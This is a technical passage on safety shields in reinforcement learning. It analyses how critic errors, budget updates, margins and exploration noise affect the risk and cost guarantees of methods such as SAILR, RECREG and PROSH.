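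which can approach 2ε. The reasoning is the same as for SAILR, without discounting. A backup step leaves the expected risk of continuing with the backup policy unchanged, and an accepted action raises it by at most εₜ. SAILR's theorem already contains the term for the start. A builder can repair RECREG's guarantee by subtracting the backup policy's starting risk before distributing the rest. If that risk is at most 0.01, the allowances should sum to 0.04 instead of 0.05. When the shield accepts a task action at the very first step, the original bound of ε is correct.

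### Teaching the task policy to stop proposing blocked actions

Blocking an action does not by itself change the value the task policy assigns to it. Early in training the critic is poor, so the shield may let a dangerous but rewarding action through several times. If going fast earned 10 then and going slow earns 6, the task policy learns to prefer going fast. Later the critic improves and the shield blocks the fast crossing. If the task policy learns only from executed actions, its value for going fast stays at 10, because the robot never goes fast again. The task policy therefore keeps proposing to go fast, and the backup policy takes over on every run.

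Recovery RL's relabelling solves only part of this problem. In a simulated task of lifting one block without toppling others, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the robot rarely succeeded without relabelling. But on the ledge, relabelling would lower the value of proposing to go fast only to 6, the same as the value of going slow.

RECREG instead updates the task policy's value for the rejected action to 0 and then lets the backup policy act:

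Q_task(s, a) = expected reward + γ · E[ max Q_task(s′, a′) ] if a is in the safe set, and 0 otherwise.

Going slow now has the higher value, 6 compared with 0. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the best values achievable under the shield's restrictions. States where the shield would reject every action also have a value of 0, so the update discourages the task policy from entering them, even if the backup policy could later bring the robot back to work.

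The proof requires rewards that are never negative, and the method would fail without this condition. If a robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches its goal, every permitted action has a negative value, and a rejected action, which has a value of 0, looks like the best choice. Adding a constant to all rewards removes the negative values, but in tasks that end when the robot reaches its goal, it also rewards the robot for taking longer.

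SAILR's penalty of −1, after which the run ends, serves the same purpose, again with non-negative task rewards. In every state where the shield might intervene, the agent must also have at least one action that the shield would accept. Wagener and colleagues have to assume this if the backup policy can use actions that the agent lacks, such as a kill switch.

### How accurate the critic has to be

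Spreading a total risk limit of ε = 0.05 evenly over 1,000 steps allows a risk of 0.00005 per step. If the critic underestimates risk by 0.0001, the shield accepts actions with a true risk of up to 0.00015. Over 1,000 steps, these risks can sum to 0.15, which makes the probability of at least one failure about 14% instead of the 5% the design allows.

An overestimate of the same size would make the shield useless. The critic would estimate the risk of a completely harmless action at 0.0001, twice the allowance, so the shield would block every action the task policy proposed. Only underestimation endangers the guarantee, but the shield must also avoid overestimation to be practical.

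The same arithmetic applies to SAILR's bound. At γ = 0.999, the effective length of a run is also 1,000 steps, so a one-sided Bellman error of 0.0001 adds 0.1 to the bound.

Ordinary training does little to make the critic this precise. Thananjeyan and colleagues, for example, train theirs by minimising the squared error. An error of 0.1 at one state adds as much to this loss as errors of 0.0001 at a million states. A critic can therefore have a very low training loss and still be wrong by several times the allowance almost everywhere.

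Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that an even split is usually too conservative and describe an alternative. It keeps a running budget, subtracts only the immediate risk of each step, and adjusts the rest given that the agent has survived. If p is the immediate risk, the new budget is (ε − p)/(1 − p). A budget of 0.05 shrinks to 0.0404 after a step with a 1% chance of failure, but stays at 0.05, a thousand times the even allowance, after a step with no immediate risk.

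This makes the critic's task far easier, but Theorem 1 no longer applies, because thresholds that stay near 0.05 sum to much more than 0.05. Losing the theorem's guarantee is serious when danger is delayed. For example, a manoeuvre might have a 5% chance of sending a car into a skid, which has a 98% chance of ending in a crash ten steps later. The manoeuvre's total risk is 4.9%, so the shield accepts it. Its immediate risk is zero, so the budget does not shrink and the task policy can repeat it. After 100 attempts, the car will almost certainly have skidded.

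The probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prevents this by dividing the remaining risk among the possible next states, so that a lucky outcome does not restore the full risk budget. It requires a known model and gives the agent a more complicated set of actions, which Goodall and Belardinelli found harder to optimise.

### Choosing a threshold for an imperfect critic

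Training a critic to an accuracy of 0.00005 is difficult, so builders usually tune the threshold by experiment. Srinivasan and colleagues tune theirs during pre-training, because doing so on the real task would be unsafe. In one simulation, an agent could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long detour. It crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2 and took the detour with a threshold of 0.05. The lower threshold made the agent more cautious, but this comparison does not show that a threshold of 0.05 keeps the failure rate below 5%.

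*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared learned critics with the true safe set of a double integrator, a simple system in which the controller sets only a moving point's acceleration. SQRL's critic captured most of the safe states, but how well it separated them from unsafe ones depended strongly on the threshold. The choice of threshold also interacts with the cost discount factor. Thananjeyan and colleagues observed that a higher factor gives earlier warning of obstacles, but that too high a factor spreads the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to distinguish.

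*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) shows how far a working threshold can lie from the theoretical one. Its critic learns from a safety reward, so high values indicate safety. Each step outside the unsafe region earns a reward of up to 1, which increases with the system's distance from danger. Entering the unsafe region brings a penalty larger than everything the system could have earned on the way there, and the penalty grows with time to cancel out discounting. An exact critic would therefore give a positive value to every state from which the system can stay safe and a negative value to every state from which it cannot, so the correct threshold is 0.

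For a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, however, a search over thresholds selected 67.38. With this threshold, the car had no violations in ten training runs with different random seeds. Without the filter, the task policy completed fewer than 2% of its episodes safely. The filter cut the average return from 46 to 7, partly because the shortest route to the goal leads through the obstacle. When Sue and colleagues applied the same filter to a separately trained task policy, 1.2% of episodes were unsafe. They attribute this to randomness in the filter's actions.

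On a real soft robotic limb, the threshold had to rise to 90. The critic had learned in a simulator whose typical error was about 15 degrees, while the limb was supposed to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. The filter kept the limb within that range, but Sue and colleagues call it "very conservative". A raised threshold acts as a safety margin against a critic that is too optimistic by up to 67 or 90 units, provided that no state has a larger error. The search shows only that the tested runs met no such state. Sue and colleagues state that the filter loses its guarantee when the critic is imperfect.

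A single margin for all states also restricts the agent where the critic is accurate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) instead varies the caution from state to state. It trains several critics to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay up for the next H steps, and averages the most pessimistic predictions. Where the critics disagree, the combined estimate drops and the shield reacts sooner. The shield then changes the proposed action as little as possible instead of replacing it. In simulations with noise, pushes and uneven ground, robots with this shield completed more episodes than robots with no shield or with one that looked only one step ahead.

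The horizon also needed tuning, and 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps the critics were harder to train and often too cautious on unfamiliar ground, which reduced the robot's reward and sometimes its success rate.

The formula of Ju and colleagues lets the shield apply less of the required correction as disagreement among the critics grows. The shield applies the full correction when the critics agree and can apply half of it or less when they disagree strongly. This avoids abrupt corrections based on unreliable estimates, but it also weakens the shield in unfamiliar states, where the robot is more likely to need it.

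## Limiting expected cost with a budget, and the critic error this tolerates

A threshold shield checks each action separately, so it can limit total risk only by allowing very little risk at each step. PROSH, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, instead gives the agent one cost budget for the whole run and lets it choose how to distribute that budget across steps. The slack in its guarantee depends only on the backup critic's error and the cost discount factor.

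### How the shield spends the budget

PROSH's critic estimates Q(s, a), the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. Q(s) without an action means the smallest of these values in state s, and the backup policy takes the action that has it. The budget x is the expected discounted cost the agent may still incur. It is part of the state the task policy sees, so the policy can learn to act boldly when x is large and carefully when it is small. At every step:

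1. The task policy proposes a probability Pₐ for each action and attaches a budget yₐ to it. This is the expected cost the agent may incur from now on if that action is drawn.
2. The shield raises any yₐ that is below Q(s, a) to Q(s, a), since the critic considers a smaller budget impossible to keep.
3. The shield computes the average budget Σ Pₐyₐ. If it is at most x, the proposal passes unchanged.
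4. Otherwise, the shield mixes in the backup action, which has the budget Q(s), with probability λ = (Σ Pₐyₐ − x) / (Σ Pₐyₐ − Q(s)). This brings the average down to exactly x.
5. The agent draws an action a with its budget y and executes it. The environment moves to a state s′, and the new budget is x′ = (y − Q(s, a))/γ + Q(s′).

If the budget x is already below Q(s), even the safest action has an estimated cost above the budget. The shield then uses the backup action and assigns it the whole budget.

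Attaching budgets to actions predates PROSH. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) had the policy choose both an action and the budget for the next step. They showed that the best choice in any state is a mixture of at most two such pairs. Their method has no shield and learns the cost and reward of the budgeted policy together, and they could not prove that this learning converges. PROSH keeps the pairs but bases its safety check on a separate critic that ignores reward. In its version for continuous actions, the task policy outputs two actions, a budget for each, and the probability of choosing between them. The shield adds the backup action as a third.

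An example by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues shows why mixing a risky action with a harmless one can earn more reward than blocking it. The limit on expected cost is 0.5, without discounting. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the harmless action has neither. A threshold shield blocks the risky action because its cost exceeds 0.5, so the agent earns no reward. Under PROSH, the task policy can propose the risky action with probability 1 and a budget of 1. The shield then computes λ = (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0) = 0.5 and executes each action half the time. The expected cost and expected reward are both 0.5, and no policy can earn a higher expected reward under this limit.

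The paper is inconsistent about the shield's second step. Its definition takes the larger of yₐ and Q(s, a), but its description of the neural network version prints the smaller. In an implementation that takes the smaller, the task policy could attach a budget of 0 to the risky action, and the action would pass without any mixing.

### Why the budget can rise after bad luck

The update in step 5 does not include the cost the agent has just incurred. The term y − Q(s, a) is the surplus, the part of the action's budget above the critic's estimate of the unavoidable cost. The shield divides this surplus by γ, because the next step's costs are discounted, and carries it over to the next state. It then adds Q(s′), the critic's estimate of the unavoidable cost from the state the agent has reached.

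Suppose an action incurs no immediate cost but has a 50% chance of leading to a bad state, where a cost of 1 is unavoidable. Otherwise it leads to a good state, where the agent can avoid all cost. Without discounting, Q(s, a) is 0.5. An agent with a budget of 0.5 can take the action but has no surplus, so its next budget is 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good one. The expected total cost is 0.5, equal to the budget.

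Subtracting the costs incurred so far would break the limit here, although it would seem more natural. No cost has been incurred yet, so the budget would stay at 0.5 in both states. The agent incurs a cost of 1 in the bad state regardless, and could still incur up to 0.5 in the good state. The expected total could then reach 0.75, which is 50% above the limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, arrive at the same update formula for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, and they reject subtraction in stochastic environments for the same reason. They prove that the expected cost stays within the budget if the critic is exact. Their rule is simpler than PROSH's because every action receives the full budget x, and the agent may take an action only if Q(s, a) ≤ x. It would block the risky action in the two-action example.

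They also handle random starting states, whereas PROSH assumes a single one. Each starting state's budget is its own unavoidable cost plus a surplus, which is the limit minus the average unavoidable cost. For example, if the limit is 10 and two equally likely starting states have unavoidable costs of 2 and 6, the average is 4, so the surplus is 6 and the budgets are 8 and 12. If the average unavoidable cost exceeds the limit, no policy can meet the limit.

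In a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result, subtraction does work, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report using it there because it performed slightly better. It also has a practical advantage over PROSH's general update, because it reduces the budget even for costs the critic failed to predict. The backup policy then takes over once the remaining budget is too small.

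### Deriving the bound

As in SAILR, the error that matters is the one-sided Bellman error σ. PROSH's backup policy takes the action the critic rates lowest, so the condition for every state and action becomes

Q(s, a) + σ ≥ c(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′) ].

Wagener and colleagues note that a function satisfying such a condition resembles a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system stays stable.

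Suppose the agent draws action a with budget y. Inserting the update formula for x′ gives

c(s, a) + γ · E[ x′ ] = y + c(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′) ] − Q(s, a) ≤ y + σ.

The shield keeps the average of y at or below x. On average, then, the cost of one step plus the discounted budget for the rest of the run is at most x + σ. The same holds at the next step, and so on. Multiplying the inequality for step t by γᵗ and adding up the first T steps makes the intermediate budgets cancel:

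E[ c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹c_T₋₁ ] + γᵀ · E[ x_T ] ≤ x₀ + σ · (1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹).

It remains to rule out that the agent runs up an ever larger debt, which would make the second term very negative. The shield ensures y ≥ Q(s, a), so the surplus is never negative and x′ is at least Q(s′). A critic with bounded values therefore keeps the budget from falling without limit, and as T grows, γᵀ removes whatever negative amount is possible. The result is

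expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + σ/(1 − γ), if x₀ ≥ Q(s₀).

By the same argument, if a run starts with x₀ ≥ Q(s₀) and the critic does not change, the budget never drops below Q(s), so the fallback never occurs. If the run starts with a smaller budget, the shortfall grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step, and the agent follows the backup policy to the end. Its expected cost is then at most Q(s₀) + σ/(1 − γ).

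The true minimal costs have σ = 0. As in SAILR, a critic error of Δ adds at most Δ for the action and γΔ for the next state, so σ is at most (1 + γ)Δ and the slack is at most (1 + γ)Δ/(1 − γ). Hamel-De le Court and colleagues round the slack bound up to 2Δ/(1 − γ) in the conference version of their paper.

An old result for ordinary reinforcement learning has nearly the same form. If an agent always takes the action rated highest by a value function with error ε, it loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy, or 198ε at γ = 0.99. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this bound to Singh and Yee. The error also enters the bound's proof twice, once for the best action and once for the action the agent takes instead.

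Two assumptions in the derivation need attention in real software. The first is that the backup policy finds the action with the lowest critic value. Continuous actions can't all be checked, so PROSH trains a second network to pick one with a low value. If the critic value of that network's choice is up to α above the minimum, and the shield uses this value as Q(s), then σ can grow by γα. At γ = 0.995, an α of 0.01 adds about 2 to the bound on expected cost.

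The other assumption is that the critic stays the same throughout an episode. PROSH's full training procedure violates this because it updates the critic at every step. If an update raises the critic's value for the current state, a budget that was sufficient before the update may no longer be. A builder can avoid this by giving the shield a frozen copy of the critic at the start of each episode while training continues on another copy.

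### An example that reaches the bound

The proof does not overstate the damage from critic error. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. One action costs 0 and the other costs 2Δ. The true minimal costs are also 0 and 2Δ, since the agent can choose the zero-cost action at every later step. The critic estimates Δ for both actions, so its error is exactly Δ on each.

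Suppose the agent starts with a budget of Δ and chooses the costly action. The critic's value equals the budget, so the shield allows it. The next budget is (Δ − Δ)/γ + Δ, which is Δ again. The shield therefore allows the costly action at every step, and the total is

2Δ + γ · 2Δ + γ² · 2Δ + … = 2Δ/(1 − γ).

The derivation gives the same figure, because Δ + (1 + γ)Δ/(1 − γ) equals 2Δ/(1 − γ). No tighter bound in terms of x₀, Δ and γ is possible for this shield.

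The overrun can also occur after the agent has used most of a large budget. Suppose Δ is 0.025 and γ is 0.995, so the costly action costs 0.05 per step, and a third action costs 1 but the critic rates it at 0.975. With a starting budget of 10, the agent can take the third action for ten steps, use up most of the remainder by mixing at the next step, and then take the 0.05 action forever. Its expected discounted cost is 19.975, even though the shield approves every step and the critic's error never exceeds 0.025.

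The full version of the PROSH paper gives several constants for the slack, and the example shows which one to use. One statement of its main theorem has 2Δ/(1 − γ), like the conference version. A later theorem has 2γΔ/(1 − γ), a summary of the theory has 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ), and a remark on convergence has γΔ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.995, these come to 400Δ, 398Δ, 202Δ and 199Δ. The agent with two actions incurs 400Δ from a starting budget of Δ, so the last two figures are too small by almost half, and 398Δ is slightly too small. The full version also measures budgets on a scale that differs by a factor of γ, so x₀ appears as x₀/γ in one statement of the main theorem. That changes the budget term by only 0.5% at γ = 0.995. A builder who needs a guarantee should use 2Δ/(1 − γ) with the budget defined as in the conference version.

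### A critic can be far from the true minimum and still be safe

If the critic is within Δ of the true minimal cost, σ is small, but σ can also be small when the critic is further off. The derivation uses only the inequality that defines σ, not the true minimum.

The clearest case is an exact critic for some fixed backup policy μ. It has σ = 0 in SAILR, and the same holds here, however poor μ is, because the lowest critic value in the next state is at most the value of what μ would do there. Suppose that after some action, following μ gives a total cost of 9 and following the best policy gives 1. Then Δ is at least 8, and the published slack is at least 3,200 at γ = 0.995, although no policy can incur more than 200 if the cost per step is at most 1. The actual slack is zero, and the only harm is lower reward, because the shield reserves a budget of 9 for an action that needs 1 and so mixes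 in the backup action more often than necessary.

A builder with several backup policies can combine their critics. For each state and action, the combined critic uses the lowest individual value, and the new backup policy takes the action with the lowest combined value. Wagener and colleagues prove that the combined σ is no larger than the largest individual σ. Combining the critics makes the shield less restrictive and keeps its guarantee.

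An earlier shield that uses a known model relies on the same logic. In *Probabilistic Shielding*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require an "inductive" upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that one application of the Bellman equation must not increase it. This is the condition σ = 0 for an undiscounted probability. PROSH has no model to compute such a bound from, so it has to accept a nonzero σ.

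Errors that are the same everywhere also do little harm. Suppose a critic with σ = 0 is shifted down by b in every state. Each action's value is b too low, but the next state's value is also b too low, which offsets all but (1 − γ)b of the error. Dividing by 1 − γ gives a slack of b. For b = 0.025, the expected cost can exceed the budget by 0.025, whereas the general bound for an error of that size allows an excess of 10. A uniform overestimate adds no slack, but it raises Q(s₀), the smallest budget with which the task policy can start.

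The critic's errors are harmful when it rates an action too low and the state that follows too high. The shield then deducts too little for the action and adds too much for the new state, so the agent gains budget it should not have. If the agent can repeat such a transition, it gains more each time, as in the example with two actions.

The bound assumes the largest such error at every step, so most runs should do better than the bound. The sum in the derivation contains the individual errors along the run, which are negative wherever the critic is pessimistic. However, a builder cannot rely on the errors being smaller on average, because the task policy learns to go where it gets the most reward for the budget it uses, and this favours places where the critic underestimates cost.

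### What the bound says for realistic settings

In most of their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a limit of 10, with γ = 0.995 and a cost of at most 1 per step. The slack is then 400Δ. The largest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200, so any policy satisfies a bound of 200 or more.

| Critic error Δ | Slack | Bound on expected cost with a starting budget of 10 | Starting budget that keeps the bound at 10 |
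|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 50 | impossible |
| 0.475 | 190 | 200, so no information | impossible |

A critic error of 0.025 doubles the limit. True costs range from 0 to 200, so this error is only 1/8,000 of the critic's range. A critic accurate to within 1% of that range can be off by as much as 2, and with an error that large there is no guarantee.

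The slack depends strongly on the discount factor γ. It is 200Δ at γ = 0.99 and 2,000Δ at γ = 0.999. Lowering γ makes the theorem easier to satisfy, but only by giving less weight to later harm.

### Keeping a margin, and what it costs

PROSH's algorithm corrects for the slack by starting each episode with a budget of d − δ, where d is the limit and δ is a margin the builder chooses. If δ is at least as large as the slack, the bound on expected cost is d or lower. With Δ = 0.01, a margin of 4 is enough, so the agent starts with a budget of 6 instead of 10.

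The margin is limited because the starting budget has to cover Q(s₀). If the critic estimates the unavoidable cost at 2, the margin can be at most 8, which is enough to tolerate an error of up to 0.02. With a larger margin, the agent follows the backup policy for the whole run. That may be acceptable early in training, but the agent then earns no more reward than the backup policy collects.

A smaller budget also lowers the expected reward. In the two-action example, a margin of 0.1 reduces the budget from 0.5 to 0.4. The agent then takes the risky action 40% of the time, and its expected reward drops by a fifth. If the critic was already accurate, this loss of reward does not improve safety.

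The margin also conflicts with the paper's result on reward, because an inexact critic can overestimate the cost of good actions, and the agent then needs extra budget to take them. For deterministic environments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that some shielded policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit d, provided it may incur a cost of up to d + 4Δ/(1 − γ). With Δ = 0.01, that is 18 instead of 10. The reward guarantee may therefore require a starting budget above the limit, whereas the safety guarantee requires one below it. This gap closes only as Δ approaches zero, but subtracting actual costs narrows it. The full version of the paper shows that the agent then needs only 2Δ of extra budget to match the best reward in a deterministic environment.

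A fixed margin also works poorly with a critic that improves during training, because a margin large enough for the inaccurate early critic is too large for the later one. As future work, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest a margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy. Setting one would require an upper bound on the critic's current error, which the algorithm does not provide.

### Exploration noise after the shield

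An agent that always executes its best guess learns little about alternatives, so training procedures add random variation to its actions. The bound covers only what the shield has approved. Theorem 5 in the full version therefore adds a term for noise. If the agent executes an arbitrary action with probability ξ at each step, and the shielded action otherwise, the expected discounted cost rises by at most

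ξ · c_max / [ (1 − γ) · (1 − (1 − ξ)γ) ],

where c_max is the largest possible cost of a step. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains an expression of the same form for the reward an agent loses by sometimes acting at random.

At γ = 0.995 and c_max = 1, taking arbitrary actions in 1% of steps adds about 134 to the bound on expected cost. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose to offset this by lowering the starting budget, but a limit of 10 can't be lowered by 134. To keep the added amount below 1, the agent could take an arbitrary action only about once in 40,000 steps.

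The figure of 134 can be reached exactly. Suppose the arbitrary action drops the robot into a pit, where it incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on, while the shielded policy alone would incur none. The discounted costs then add up to the formula's value. The same noise would do far less damage in an environment where the robot can recover from any single mistake, but the theorem gives the same figure for both environments.

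PROSH's implementation instead adds Gaussian noise, listed as N(0, 0.2), to every action after the shield has produced it. The resulting action almost never exactly matches the one the shield approved, so Theorem 5 can describe this noise only with ξ = 1, which makes its noise term 200. The theorem does not prove that small disturbances are harmless, though they may well be in practice.

The derivation above gives a more useful way to account for such noise, provided the shield updates the budget with the critic's value for the action the agent actually executed. A disturbed action raises the bound only if its value exceeds the budget y, and then only the excess counts. If the excess averages 0.01 per step, counting actions within the budget as zero, the bound rises by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), or 2. A builder can record the excess during training and compare it with the margin.

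It is better to add the noise before the check. The software first disturbs the candidate actions, then looks up their critic values, raises their budgets where necessary and computes the mixture. Every executed action has then passed the shield, and the noise adds nothing to the bound. The agent still explores, except where the disturbed action's critic value is too high.

PROSH also explores by switching to the backup policy partway through some episodes, which gives the critic data on what happens under that policy. This keeps the guarantee, since the backup action always fits the budget as long as x ≥ Q(s). But the implementation adds Gaussian noise to these actions too, so they need the same check.

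### Chance and the loss of reward

The safety bound holds in stochastic environments, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove optimality only for deterministic ones. The limitation comes from the budget update, which gives the same surplus to every possible next state, whether or not the agent can use it there.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a workshop or an empty room, and there is no discounting. In the workshop, the agent can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, or do nothing at no cost. The empty room offers no reward. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy always takes the reward when it reaches the workshop, for an expected reward and cost of 0.5. PROSH gives the agent a budget of 0.5 in both rooms, but the agent has no use for it in the empty room. In the workshop, it can therefore take the reward only half the time, and the expected reward falls to 0.25.

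The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding* avoids this loss because it sets a separate budget for each possible next state, which could be 1 for the workshop and 0 for the empty room. Checking that these budgets average out to the current one requires the probability of each next state, which a method without a model doesn't have. As a substitute, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning a "risk-worthiness" function that gives more of the budget to states where it is worth more.

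The reward lost to the equal split depends on the task. Brahmanage and Kumar measured this loss for their version of the update in a grid world with a known model, where they could compute the best possible policy by linear programming. They varied the probability that the agent moves in the intended direction. Their method always stayed within the cost limit and earned slightly less than the best policy, and the gap closed as movement became more reliable. Neighbouring cells in a grid world usually offer similar opportunities, so an equal split loses little reward. The loss could be much larger in a task with rare but valuable opportunities, like the workshop.

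## Training the critic so that its errors fall on the safe side

A shield's guarantee is at risk mainly when the backup critic underestimates costs, so it is safer for the critic to overestimate them. Ordinary training tends to produce underestimates because the critic learns from the lowest of several noisy estimates.

### Why cost critics underestimate

Suppose the next state offers two actions, each with a true future cost of 1. The critic's estimate for each is off by +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, independently of the other, so both estimates are correct on average. The Bellman update uses the lower estimate, which is 1.2 only if both errors are positive, a quarter of the time, and 0.8 otherwise. The lower estimate therefore averages 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is 0.1 too low. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.8.

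The bias accumulates because each update builds on the values of later states. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step, whichever of two actions it takes. At γ = 0.995 its true future cost is 0.1/0.005 = 20. If fresh noise of ±0.2 enters every update, the learned average settles where

Q = 0.1 + 0.995 · (Q − 0.1),

which gives Q = 0.1. Noise of only 1% has hidden almost the entire cost, and a shield would consider a budget of 10 ample. This is an extreme case. Real critics share part of their error between actions, and if both estimates were always wrong by the same amount, taking the minimum would add no bias.

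With continuous actions, a network called the backup actor picks PROSH's backup action. It causes the same bias because it searches for actions with a low estimated cost, which favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. SAILR allows a fixed backup policy, and a critic for such a policy avoids this source of bias. The critic's update averages over actions that the policy chose independently of the critic, so errors with a mean of zero cancel out.

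Missing data is a separate problem. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from. The estimate of what is safe then gets worse, which eventually makes the policy less safe. For methods that, like PROSH, reuse data from earlier policies, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Spaan and Kooij, 2026) attributes constraint violations to underestimated costs and to exploration that ignores cost.

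### The bias measured in MICE

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) checked for this bias in two constrained learning methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps that should keep the predicted cost within the limit. PID Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight according to how far the cost is from the limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) warns that methods with an adjustable penalty of this kind are highly susceptible to errors in the cost estimate. Neither CPO nor PID Lagrangian has a shield, so the critic only influences how the policy changes.

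Gao and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. In every environment they show, the estimates were consistently too low during training. The researchers call the gap significant but show it only in graphs and don't state its size for any environment, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its magnitude.

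It also doesn't establish why the critics underestimate cost. The critics in these methods estimate the value of states under the current policy, and their updates contain no minimum over actions. Gao and colleagues argue that the policy update has the same effect as a minimum, since it moves the policy towards actions with low cost estimates. But a critic would also underestimate cost if its estimates lagged behind a policy that was becoming riskier.

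The MICE correction stores states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. It adds an artificial cost to any state that resembles them, based on the ten most similar stored states. The weight of this added cost rises when the critic's estimate is below the sampled cost and falls when it is above. With MICE, the estimates were significantly higher than those of the uncorrected methods, and the underestimation approached zero. Average costs exceeded the limit of 25 less often, with similar or better reward. On four running tasks with a speed limit, average costs stayed below the cost limit throughout training.

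Adding a constant cost everywhere did not work as well as the memory-based cost. When Gao and colleagues tried constants of 3, 5 and 15, reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimates without separating dangerous states from harmless ones.

MICE is designed to bring the critic's average error to zero, but a shield's guarantee depends on the largest one-sided error, so MICE does not make the critic an upper bound. Its proof of convergence covers only a finite table of values that the agent updates infinitely often. The proof also requires multiplying the weight of the added cost by γⁿ at the n-th update. At γ = 0.99, this factor is below 1% after 460 updates, so the correction fades even if a neural network critic still underestimates the cost.

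### Conservative critics

The best-known remedy comes from Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. Their critic estimates the probability of failure, and training minimises

½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ] − α · ( E_policy[ Q ] − E_data[ Q ] ).

The first part of the loss is the usual squared error. The second raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would take and lowers them for actions in the recorded data, with α setting the strength. Recorded outcomes can correct the critic's estimates for actions in the data, but there are few or no outcomes to correct its estimates for actions the policy favours and has rarely tried.

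In a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the result of this minimisation is

Q(s, a) = target + α · ( π(a|s) / p(a|s) − 1 ),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and p(a|s) is that action's share of the data for state s. Suppose the task policy crosses the ledge fast 75% of the time, but only 25% of the recorded crossings were fast. With α = 0.1, the estimate for going fast rises by 0.2, and the estimate for going slow falls by 0.07. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimate rises by 0.13, and this average can never fall.

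The method therefore overestimates the policy's average risk but can underestimate the risk of individual actions. It lowers the risk estimates for the cautious actions that a bold task policy rarely takes, which are the actions a shield falls back on. If the same proportions held in every state, the one-sided Bellman error could reach 0.07. In a PROSH shield with γ = 0.995, that would allow a slack of 13.

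Leaving out the lowering term avoids this. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains on a fixed dataset and only raises the estimates for the policy's actions. If the critic is a table and the averages are exact, no entry then falls below its target, so the one-sided Bellman error is zero. But the additions accumulate, so at γ = 0.995, raising every target by 0.05 raises the estimated future cost by 10, which uses up a budget of 10 before the agent acts.

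Such overestimates of risk are also hard to correct, because the shield blocks the action and the critic gets no data showing that its estimate was too high. When the critic underestimates the risk, the shield allows the action, and the resulting harm corrects the estimate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use their critic to filter the task policy's actions. The filter draws up to 100 actions and, in the practical version they describe, executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that estimate is above the threshold. This reintroduces the bias from taking a minimum, because the chosen action tends to be one whose risk the critic underestimates. If all 100 actions were equally risky and the critic's errors were independent and normally distributed, the chosen action's estimate would be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average.

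Their bound on failures holds with high probability after every policy update:

P(failure) ≤ χ + (e − o)/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the tolerated probability of failure, e is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and o is the critic's average overestimate. The last term covers the change of policy, where δ limits the size of the update and ε is the largest average change in risk in any state, with the average taken over the new policy's actions. Overestimation tightens the bound. An average underestimate of 0.001 makes o negative and adds 0.1 to the bound at γ = 0.99.

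The last term makes the bound hard to use. Gao and colleagues prove a bound with the same term for MICE, and with their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the term equals 1,400ε. For it to add at most one percentage point of risk, ε would have to stay below about 0.000007. The experiments are more encouraging, with failure rates during training up to 50% lower than those of earlier methods across five simulated domains. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent has to fail a few times during training.

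### Adding caution only where the critic is uncertain

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative critics inflate or flatten the estimated costs. A policy network improves by following the slope of the critic, so it gets little guidance if all actions look about equally dangerous. Their uncertain safety critic varies the strength of the conservative term according to uncertainty, which it estimates by how strongly a small change to a recorded sample would alter the critic's parameters. The term's weight grows with the logarithm of this estimate and doubles if the predicted cost is above average.

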